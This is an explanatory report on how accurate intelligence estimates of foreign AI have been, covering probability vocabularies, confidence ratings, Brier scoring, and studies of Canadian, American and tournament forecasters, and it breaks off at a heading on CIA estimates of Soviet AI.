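# How accurate government intelligence estimates of AI have been

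## What an intelligence estimate is and how its accuracy is measured

An intelligence estimate is a government agency's written judgement, based on secret and open sources, about what is true or likely abroad. The CIA was writing estimates of Soviet artificial intelligence in the 1960s. Governments now want to know how capable other countries' AI is, how fast it will advance, and whether a programme under pressure can continue. They use the answers to make decisions on export controls and defence, so their accuracy matters. Outsiders can rarely check it because agencies keep most estimates secret, and the published ones often lack the odds and dates needed to judge them right or wrong.

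### Who writes estimates

The most authoritative US intelligence estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint judgement of the intelligence agencies on one question. The National Intelligence Council runs the process. It is a group of senior analysts and outside experts inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 Harvard memo on how Congress uses intelligence, describes the steps. A council officer writes terms of reference, which set the questions, schedule and division of work. Analysts from several agencies draft a text and the council criticises it. Agency representatives then go through the draft line by line and attach a confidence level to each of the key judgements, which are the main conclusions stated at the front. The heads of the agencies approve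 the result. The process normally takes several months and can take more than a year.

The evidence for intelligence estimates comes from human agents, intercepted signals, overhead surveillance and open material such as foreign media and websites, according to *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. The briefing describes National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) as most valuable on subjects where outside experts lack access to information. On broad questions, such as how China will evolve over 20 years, it says NIEs may be no more accurate than the work of leading academics. AI falls between these two cases because researchers publish a great deal of AI work, while companies and armies hide the rest.

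An authoritative estimate can also be inaccurate. The 2002 NIE on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was the most authoritative kind of American estimate, and parts of it were badly wrong. The agencies produced it in about four weeks. A later review by senior intelligence officials, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the analysts who draft an NIE have usually also written the earlier papers it draws on. Agreement among the agencies may therefore provide less independent evidence than it appears to. An NIE can include dissents, which are sometimes more useful to a reader than the agreed text.

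The annual threat assessment, which Congress requires by law, is an official joint view that covers more subjects than an NIE, but in less depth. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) concentrates on threats in the coming year and covers subjects from fentanyl to the Arctic. AI is one heading under technology and gets a short passage, whereas an NIE would devote a whole paper to it.

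A single agency can also write an assessment alone, in which case it gives only that agency's view. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), for example, carries a notice that it reflects a CIA perspective and that the CIA did not coordinate it with other agencies. The assessment it reviewed was nominally joint, but its organisers left out the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. An assessment's label is therefore only a rough guide to how many agencies support its judgements.

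That guide may be getting less reliable. The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'* (2026), a Reuters report, cites officials who say that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025 and that the council's output slowed. The CIA says it "participates fully", and an ODNI official says production is close to its historical trend.

### Kent's odds and the official yardsticks

In March 1951 the agencies issued an NIE that called a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff later asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that oversaw the drafting of such papers, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and that the planner had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board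 members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One had meant 20%, another 80%, and the rest fell in between.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to stop this from happening again. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50%, "probably not" meant 30% and "almost certainly not" meant 7%. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers such as "serious" in front of it.

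Many colleagues resisted Kent's attempt to put numbers on judgements. He called them the "poets" and reported their complaint that he was giving language a bogus precision. The CIA's note to a later reprint of Kent concedes that his attempt "did not prevail". But the confusion he had found was real. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey from the same period in which readers broadly agreed on what "probable" and its near equivalents meant but disagreed about much of the rest.

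Official tables came decades later. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed one in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. In the United States, Congress responded to the Iraq failure with a 2004 law telling the agencies to check whether their papers expressed uncertainty properly. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which analysts call Intelligence Community Directive 203, contains the current American table. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British one, produced by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post within the Joint Intelligence Organisation that sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts. Both tables are probability yardsticks, which tie each permitted word to a range of percentages.

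| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
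| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British probability scales do not quite match. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and a reader would probably take those as different forecasts. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, and it has no term for exactly even odds.

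A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of American assessments estimates in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" all the time, but a reader can't be sure that the author had the official percentages in mind.

### Likelihood and confidence

A probability yardstick covers only how likely analysts think something is. Analytic confidence is their judgment of how good their evidence is. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because they know all there is to know about fair coins. An analyst might also put a 50% chance on a rival army fielding an AI system next year, but with low confidence because the estimate relies on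 one unreliable source. New information could change the army forecast a lot but is unlikely to change the estimate for the coin.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. AI's complexity and volatility should therefore lower the ratings, however good the sources are. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

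Both readers and analysts confuse confidence with likelihood. In 2007 the American agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran could not make enough plutonium for a weapon until about 2015. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a teaching page on the language of estimates, points out that this judgment doesn't state a likelihood. It could mean high confidence in a 60% chance or in a 95% chance, which are very different forecasts.

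The best-documented dispute over confidence concerns the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin aspired to help Donald Trump win, but the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The public version (ODNI, 2017) explained that judgements often include both a likelihood and a confidence level. Yet Friedman and colleagues observe that its key judgements used none of the likelihood terms in its own glossary. In its 2025 review, the CIA sided with the lower rating, arguing that high confidence requires good information from several sources and that this judgement relied on a single secret report. That criticism of the evidence does not establish whether the judgement was true.

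The accuracy of an estimate's likelihood judgements can be measured. Confidence levels have no percentages attached, so the most one can do is collect many judgements and check whether those made with high confidence prove correct more often than those made with low confidence.

### Four kinds of claim about AI

Kent opened his essay with a briefing on a photographed airfield. It was a fact that the airfield existed. It was a judgement that the airfield was military, though the people who ran it knew the answer. Any prediction that they would lengthen the runways was a guess about something perhaps nobody knew, because they might not have decided. Claims about foreign AI also range from facts to judgements to guesses, and the evidence that would settle them varies too.

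A claim about present capability concerns what a system can do now, such as whether a rival's army has drones that pick their own targets or whether a foreign company's model can write working attack code. Somebody already knows the answer, and outsiders can learn it by testing a released model, examining captured equipment, or reading the archives years later. Tests on a released model are better at proving an ability than disproving one, because the testers may have used the model badly or the company may be holding back a stronger version.

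The capability gap is how far one country's AI or computing trails another's, usually measured in months or years. Checking a claim that the gap is nine months requires giving both sides the same test and knowing when each first reached a given score. Different tests will give different gaps, and the gap in chips may differ from the gap in models. Intelligence agencies are further handicapped because National Intelligence Estimates deal with foreign developments and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, do not directly compare foreign capabilities with American ones. In late 1990, American intelligence assessments concluded that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months, but the ground war took days. A former congressional staff member complained that the Senate's intelligence committee had never received an assessment of American forces against Iraqi ones,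 or even been told that stealth aircraft would take part. In AI, private companies hold much of the information about the home country's capabilities.

Timeline claims give a date by which something will, or will not, happen. They are the easiest claims to check when the milestone is well defined. To check a claim that a country will have a certain system by the end of 2027, one waits until then and looks. Claims that something will *not* happen before a date are harder to confirm. If Iran had no plutonium for a weapon in 2015, that would fit the judgement that it lacked the ability, but it would fit a decision not to try equally well.

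Finally, a durability estimate is a judgement of whether a programme, policy or government will survive pressure. One example is the claim that Chinese companies cannot keep producing frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, while American export controls limit their supply of chips. A fair test requires the pressure, the period and the definition of failure to be fixed in advance. Without a period, a claim that something "cannot last" can never be proved wrong. If Washington loosens the controls halfway through, the claim can no longer be tested. A programme can also survive in name while achieving very little, so two honest judges may disagree about whether it lasted.

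These claims need separate scores because an agency can be right about what a country has today and wrong about whether the country can sustain it. Averaging the two scores would hide both results.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an agency calls a hundred events 80% likely, about eighty of them should happen. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, checked this for ten documents, two of them declassified summaries of NIEs and the rest forecasts by private firms. Readers had rated 34 of the statements about 80% likely, and 28 of those (82%) came true. The match was worse at 60%, where seven of 15 events happened and perfect calibration would have been nine.

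Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic. Useful forecasts also need discrimination, which is how well they separate the events that happen from those that don't.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, responds to both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

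$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

If an agency makes ten forecasts at 90% and seven come true, each success carries a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure a penalty of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average penalty is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. The agency was right seven times in ten but scored no better than a person who said 50% every time, because its three misses at 90% carried such large penalties. Had it forecast 70% each time, each success would have carried a penalty of 0.09 and each failure 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is due to bad calibration and equals the square of the gap between the 90% forecast and the 70% that came true.

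The agency cannot score better than 0.21 by giving all ten events the same probability. To do better, it has to discriminate, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If it had given 80% to the seven events that happened and 40% to the three that did not, its score would have been 0.076, even though each of these forecasts is less confident than its earlier 90%.

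Ten forecasts are also too few to prove that an agency with this record is overconfident, though it probably is. If each event had a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, seven or fewer would still happen about 7% of the time. The public record on AI is seldom even this long for any one agency, and most of it lacks percentages. Lehner and colleagues make the related point that calibration contributes very little to judging any one forecast. Scores are suited to judging collections of forecasts, while a single estimate that went wrong calls for a close review of its evidence and reasoning.

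### Why intelligence forecasts are hard to score

Under ODNI's rules, analysts should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, and should not dodge difficult judgements to avoid being wrong. Someone scoring an estimate's accuracy would want the same things, but published estimates often fall short of these rules.

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable. Even the official terms are too broad to score precisely. "Likely" covers 55% to 80% in the American table. If the event happens, a forecast of 55% scores about 0.20 on the Brier score, where lower is better, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04.

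The British government prefers to state probabilities in words because numbers might look more precise than the evidence allows. That worry is reasonable, but in the best test of it, the finer numbers held real information. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, and rounded them into bands like those of the official vocabularies. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

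Scorers can partly work around vague wording. Lehner and colleagues had five people read an NIE on Iraq and say what probability its wording conveyed. For the statement that outside actors were not likely to be "a major driver of violence", the five answers ranged from 70% to 85%, close enough to average. Widely scattered answers would have shown that the statement was nearly meaningless. Other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, then judged what had happened. One called the statement definitely false, and another could not answer because "major driver" was too unclear. Canadian researchers did not have to infer probabilities because the analysts whose forecasts they scored had supplied numbers.

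Someone other than the analyst should do this, because analysts may misremember their own forecasts. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which political experts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 points closer to the truth than they were. Lehner and colleagues suspect that analysts do the same with vague wording, remembering "may occur" as "probable" if the event happened and as "improbable" if it did not.

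A missing date makes a forecast harder to score than a vague word does, because a panel of readers cannot fairly supply the date. If an agency writes that a country "will" develop some AI system without saying when, the scorer has to choose a deadline, and that choice can decide whether the forecast counts as correct. Britain's published forecasts of AI in cyber attacks are unusual because they cover a stated period.

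A forecast can look wrong because a government acted on it. Suppose analysts warn that a rival is buying enough advanced chips to catch up in two years, and their government blocks the sale. The rival stays behind and the forecast looks wrong, even though the warning may have been very useful. Lehner and colleagues accept that this could happen but object to using it as a reason never to score forecasts. They propose sorting forecasts by whether they plausibly changed events and comparing the groups. Forecasters can also help by stating what will happen if nobody intervenes. Early warnings of improbable events are less of a problem than people tend to think, because a set of warnings at 10% is well calibrated if nine in ten never come true.

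None of these remedies helps with papers that nobody outside government can read. Officials have reasons for choosing which papers to release. The CIA (2025) published its critical review of the 2016 election assessment because its director, John Ratcliffe, decided to declassify it. In February 2026 the agency retracted or revised 19 of its reports and posted redacted versions of three, so readers cannot check the other 16. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, an essay by a former senior intelligence officer, argues that the three posted reports show no failure of analysis.

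The bias can run in either direction. Leaders like to publish successes, while their successors and official inquiries tend to reveal failures such as the Iraq estimate. Publishing only an estimate's key judgements adds further distortion, because it leaves out some of the qualifications. The success rate among published estimates of AI therefore cannot be taken as the agencies' overall rate, and without knowing what they withheld, we cannot tell whether it makes them look more accurate than they are.

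## How accurate scored intelligence forecasts have been, and which methods improve them

Researchers with access to an agency's secret papers can score everything a unit wrote, which avoids the bias in what officials publish. Few researchers have had this access, and none of the collections they scored is about AI. The largest collection comes from a Canadian office whose forecasts were very accurate. American reports were much less accurate in the closest comparable test, although part of the error may have come from the people who interpreted the reports.

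### The Canadian forecasts

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes assessments of foreign affairs for senior Canadian officials. Between 2005 and 2011, analysts in its Middle East and Africa division rated the likelihood of the forecasts in their drafts using nine values between 0 and 10 out of 10, but left these numbers out of the finished reports. According to an article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean.

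Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, narrowed 3,881 judgements by 15 analysts to 1,514 forecasts. They first excluded explanations of past or current events, which made up a quarter of the judgements, and conditional forecasts, which say what is likely if something else happens first and made up another 15%. Of the remaining 2,315 forecasts, the analysts had put numbers on 1,943 and considered the wording of the others, such as "could" or "might", too vague to translate into numbers. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then checked what had happened and could give a clear yes or no for 1,562 forecasts. They agreed on 90% of a sample of 50 that both coded. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 more forecasts because a team had written them or some data was missing. One of the forecasts they kept gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries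 would decide to start a war within six months.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, when answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{variability} - \text{discrimination} + \text{calibration error}$$

$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

Variability is $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$, where $\bar{o}$ is the share of events that happened. A forecaster who gave that share as the probability of every event would get a score equal to the variability. The analysts removed 0.182 of the 0.240 variability, or 76%, by giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock removed about 20%. The square root of the calibration error gives a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between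 the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

In randomly chosen pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, the analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure of discrimination was 95% for senior analysts and 91% for junior analysts.

Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often, by about eight percentage points on average. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policy. Yet they rarely hedged by answering near 50%, and few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%. Mandel and Barnes suspect this pattern arose because the analysts had to defend each forecast to their managers and often to other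 experts. The study could not test that explanation because it had no comparison group of analysts who worked without such review.

Leaving out the vague forecasts might have made the unit look more accurate than it was, so Mandel and Barnes also tested the effect of including them. When they added the forecasts that the experts could not settle, coding their outcomes as partial or unknown, the average Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead added the forecasts without numerical probabilities, treating each as a 50% forecast, it rose to 0.097. Both are still good scores.

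Later studies found much the same. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined 3,622 forecasts, this time translating the words in the reports into probabilities. Only 2,013 could be scored, because the wording of the other 44% was too imprecise. The scored forecasts were again well calibrated, discriminating and underconfident. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this research and found high accuracy whether or not the analysts had supplied numbers. It also found that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own understanding of words like "likely".

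### Whether the questions were easy

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers raised the main objection in *Judging political judgment* (2014). Forecasting the weather is much easier in Phoenix than in St. Louis, they pointed out, so a good score means little until one knows which city the forecaster lives in. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were certain or nearly certain of the right answer. The experts sorted the questions into easier and harder ones afterwards, when hindsight could make a surprising event look predictable. Even the "harder" questions were harder only than others in the same set.

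The 76% figure does not resolve this objection, because variability measures the mix of outcomes, not how predictable they were. Suppose someone asks ten times whether the sun will rise tomorrow and ten times whether it will fail to rise. Half the events happen, so variability is at its maximum of 0.25, yet anyone could account for all of it with correct forecasts. The Canadian set also mixed forecasts that something would happen with forecasts that it would not.

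*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports two tests of the objection that easy questions explained the results. In the first, the key judgements at the front of the reports scored as well as the rest. They should have scored worse if the objection were right, since analysts presumably save that space for matters of substance. In the second, forecasts made with near certainty (5% or less, or 95% or more) discriminated less well than the others. They should have discriminated best, because near certainty suggests an easy question.

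These tests make it unlikely that trivial forecasts alone produced the good scores. But analysts choose key judgements for their importance, and an important question can have an obvious answer. Neither study ran the stronger test of comparing the analysts' scores with those of outsiders, or of a simple rule such as "nothing will change", on the same questions. The Canadian results are good evidence that the analysts had the right level of confidence in their forecasts, but it remains unclear how well they could have predicted difficult events.

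### American reports and a classified market

Lehner and colleagues found American intelligence products reasonably calibrated. Their ten documents contained 144 forecasts that experts could check, and events described as more likely happened more often. But at six of the seven probability levels with enough forecasts to plot, events happened less often than the wording implied, which suggests slight overconfidence. Forecasts in the two NIEs looked similar to those from the private firms Jane's and Stratfor, but two documents are too few to judge NIEs in general.

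*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) describes a harder test, which used secret reports. Stastny and Lehner wrote 99 questions based on passages in 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014, each with contributions from several agencies. Five experienced analysts read the reports and judged what probability they implied for each question, though usually only two or three analysts covered any given question. The same questions went onto a prediction market on a classified network, where intelligence staff used points to buy and sell shares in possible outcomes. The share price served as the market's probability.

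The reports' implied probabilities were 42 percentage points away from the outcome on average, and the market's were 30 points away. The market had more recent information, but this probably explains little of the gap, because the market's lead was largest on the questions posted soonest after a report came out. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for current events, the reports' average error fell only to 39 points.

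Both methods gave probabilities that were too high overall. Readers took the reports to rate 24 events at around 70%, and eight of those occurred. They took the reports to rate another 22 at around 50%, and two occurred. By Stastny and Lehner's counts, 18 of all 99 events happened. Giving every question the same probability, anywhere from 0% to 35%, would have produced a Brier score of 0.18 or better. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, gives scores of 0.19 for the market and 0.25 for the reports. The comparison with a constant probability is rough because Mandel's averages count a question once for each reader, but the reports scored no better than answering 50% to every question would have.

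Mandel used these scores to argue that the study had not measured the reports themselves. The readers had written down their own forecasts just before inferring each report's forecast, and the two correlated at 0.52. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports (a correlation of 0.98, though from only five people). The most accurate reader scored 0.145 and the least accurate 0.362, so the reports' scores would have changed with different readers. The readers' own forecasts, made alone, scored 0.194, about the same as the market, and improved to 0.150 after they had read the reports.

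This objection weakens the claim that the market beats traditional analysis. It is a weaker defense of the reports, because ministers and generals also have to interpret them. On 22 of the 83 questions where at least two people read the same report, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more. The reasoning in the reports may have been more useful than the forecasts. In 37 cases readers moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the report's, and in 32 of those they became more accurate.

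### The IARPA tournament

The largest body of evidence comes from people who mostly did not work for intelligence agencies. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American agencies, had five university-based groups compete to forecast world events. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that after two years the Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

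*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments the project ran inside the competition. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. At the end of the first year, the project put the top 2% of participants, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The paper's scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to match the scale used above.

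| Second-year group | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, trained teams had 28% less error than untrained people working alone. Teamwork accounted for most of the difference. Training did not help teams in the first or last week. Participants chose which questions to answer, so these averages are not perfectly comparable, but the advantages of training and teamwork remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

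The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain because the project selected them for past accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of teaming them up from their existing talent. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Their skill was evidently more than luck, since they did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as lucky forecasters would have. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that forecasting skill was consistent over time among 743 participants, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it.

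Calibration was also good. Over three years and 494,552 forecasts, Moore and colleagues found overconfidence of about three percentage points, and only one point among people who had both training and a team. The participants could still be surprised. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the trained teams scored worse on that question than untrained people working alone.

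Tetlock and Mellers say that their best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. They also cite a 2013 *Washington Post* column reporting that forecasts from the tournament were more accurate than the intelligence community's own. That comparison would matter a great deal here if the data were public, but the column is their only source for it.

### Longer horizons, technology and secret programmes

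Estimates of AI often look several years ahead. Almost all of these scored forecasts covered much shorter periods: 96% of the Canadian ones covered less than a year, and tournament participants made theirs an average of 76 days before the question closed. The table shows how quickly accuracy can fall as forecasts look further ahead. Even the superforecasters had more than three times as much error in a question's first week as in its last. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more. The Canadian forecasts of more than six months discriminated about as well as the shorter ones, but so few ran past a year that they provide little evidence of how accurate a judgement about China's chip industry in 2030 would be.

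Accuracy may also depend on who chooses the question. The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts, so where they had little evidence they could write "might" or make no forecast. They would not have that option if a minister asked them when a rival will match the best American AI model. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) measures how accurately officials answer questions that somebody else chose. Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, most of them from NATO countries and partners. Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

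The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They were at least as overconfident on the questions about the future. The survey measured quick, individual answers that nobody reviewed the way a manager reviews an intelligence report. The difference from the Canadian results may therefore be due to the review process, the choice of questions, the analysts' expertise or some mixture of these. Still, the difference suggests that an expert's spoken answer to a question about foreign AI deserves much less trust than the Canadian scores imply.

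The closest evidence on secret programmes concerns nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, whose work Friedman summarises, scored 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American NIEs. The judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. A hidden weapons programme resembles a hidden AI project more than an election does, so this result is probably more relevant to AI than the larger Canadian one. The improvement might not carry over to AI, because analysts watching for a bomb know roughly which facilities and materials a country needs, while the requirements for advanced AI keep changing.

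Forecasts about technology also tend to have less definite outcomes. Even with ordinary political events, the experts in the Canadian study could not determine whether about one in five of the forecasts that gave numerical probabilities had come true. People would surely disagree more about whether a country had achieved "AI leadership" or "parity" than about who had won an election. It is reasonable to expect a well-run unit to be calibrated on AI questions that it can settle within a year, such as whether a named company will release a model by a given date, but the scored record gives no basis for trusting its five-year forecasts as much.

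### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The American law that followed the Iraq failure also required agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", set procedures meant to protect analysts from their own biases. Perhaps the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

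Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, show how analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can favour the explanation with less support. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support explanation A and one strongly contradicts it, while one piece weakly supports explanation B and one weakly contradicts it. ACH ranks B above A because it counts only the evidence against each explanation.

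They then tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had to work out which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH and used it on the task, while the other half worked however they liked and were trained afterwards. The analysts were told each tribe's share of the population, 12 clues about the person, such as age and language, and how common each trait was in each tribe, so the correct probability for each tribe could be calculated.

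The ACH group was better at judging which clues were useful, but the group without ACH was slightly more accurate, and its probabilities came closer to obeying the rules of probability. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the analysts in this experiment had used the information and found that the ACH group was less likely to take account of the tribes' sizes. An analyst who ignores the sizes can easily mistake a member of a large tribe for a member of a small one.

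Official handbooks claim, without citing evidence, that ACH improves accuracy, and the experiment casts serious doubt on that claim. But the trial was small, and its participants had on average only 14 months' experience. They were also given the four hypotheses, whereas in real work ACH might help by making analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for rockets. Friedman's survey supports the general idea of comparing alternatives. Half the officials judged the chance that one group had killed more civilians than another, and half judged the chance of the reverse. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why the statement in front of them might be true than why it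 might be false. Analysts can guard against this by giving every explanation a probability and making the probabilities add up to 100%, which ACH does not require.

### Training and numerical probabilities

Even very brief training can improve forecasts. Friedman gave a random group of officials an explanation, with a graph, of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which took them about two minutes. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, a reduction in error of about 6%. Almost all of the gain came from greater caution. Each person took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted. The tournament's training took longer, and its benefits were still visible months later.

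The same two-minute warning could have made the Canadian analysts worse at forecasting, because they were already too cautious. An agency should therefore measure its analysts' bias before deciding what to teach them.

The evidence for using numbers is strong, but how much they improve accuracy over words depends heavily on how many levels the verbal scale has. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the tournament's forecasts to "likely" or "unlikely", the average error rose by 31%. Rounding to a three-level scale, similar to low, moderate and high confidence, raised it by 12%. Rounding to the seven ranges in ODNI's current table raised it by only 0.7%, or 6% for the superforecasters. Most forecasters would therefore lose very little information by using seven well-defined terms.

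That calculation assumes readers take each term to mean the middle of its official range. Mandel and Irwin found that readers often don't, and the disagreements over the American reports showed the same problem. The main benefit of giving a number is that readers can't mistake it for a different one. Using numbers doesn't eliminate overconfidence. When Friedman's officials had to answer in words, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

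### Averaging and recalibration

Combining several people's judgements has produced some of the largest gains. In the experiment on ACH, Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. For example, if an analyst's chances for the four tribes added up to 130%, the adjustment brought the total to 100%. They then averaged the results across analysts. Together these steps cut the average error by 61%, without new evidence or further work by the analysts. The puzzle had a known answer and everyone saw the same clues, so the gain on real questions could be quite different. Averaging also cannot remove an error that everyone shares, such as one caused by a single false report.

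The Good Judgment Project's winning formula gave more weight to better forecasters and recent forecasts than a simple average would, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%. The last step makes sense when people have different evidence. If several of them independently reach 70%, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability.

Mandel and Barnes tried a similar correction on the Canadian forecasts, which were too timid. They replaced each probability $f$ with

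$$t = \frac{f^{a}}{f^{a} + (1-f)^{a}}$$

When $a$ is 1, the forecast stays the same, and larger values push it away from 50%. The best value was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into about 92% and one of 25% into about 8%. The typical gap between forecast and frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Discrimination does not change, because the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order. By the decomposition above, the Brier score would therefore fall from 0.074 to about 0.060. A simpler version that used only the unit's nine values did nearly as well, though it turned every 90% forecast into a certainty.

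Mandel and Barnes fitted the value of 2.2 to the same 1,514 forecasts they used to measure the improvement, so new forecasts would probably improve less. They advise other agencies to study their own records before copying the correction. It would have worsened the already poor forecasts of Friedman's officials. No agency has published a scored record of its AI forecasts, and without one, anyone correcting them would have to guess whether to make them bolder or more cautious.

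## The CIA on Soviet artificial intelligence, 1961 to 1966

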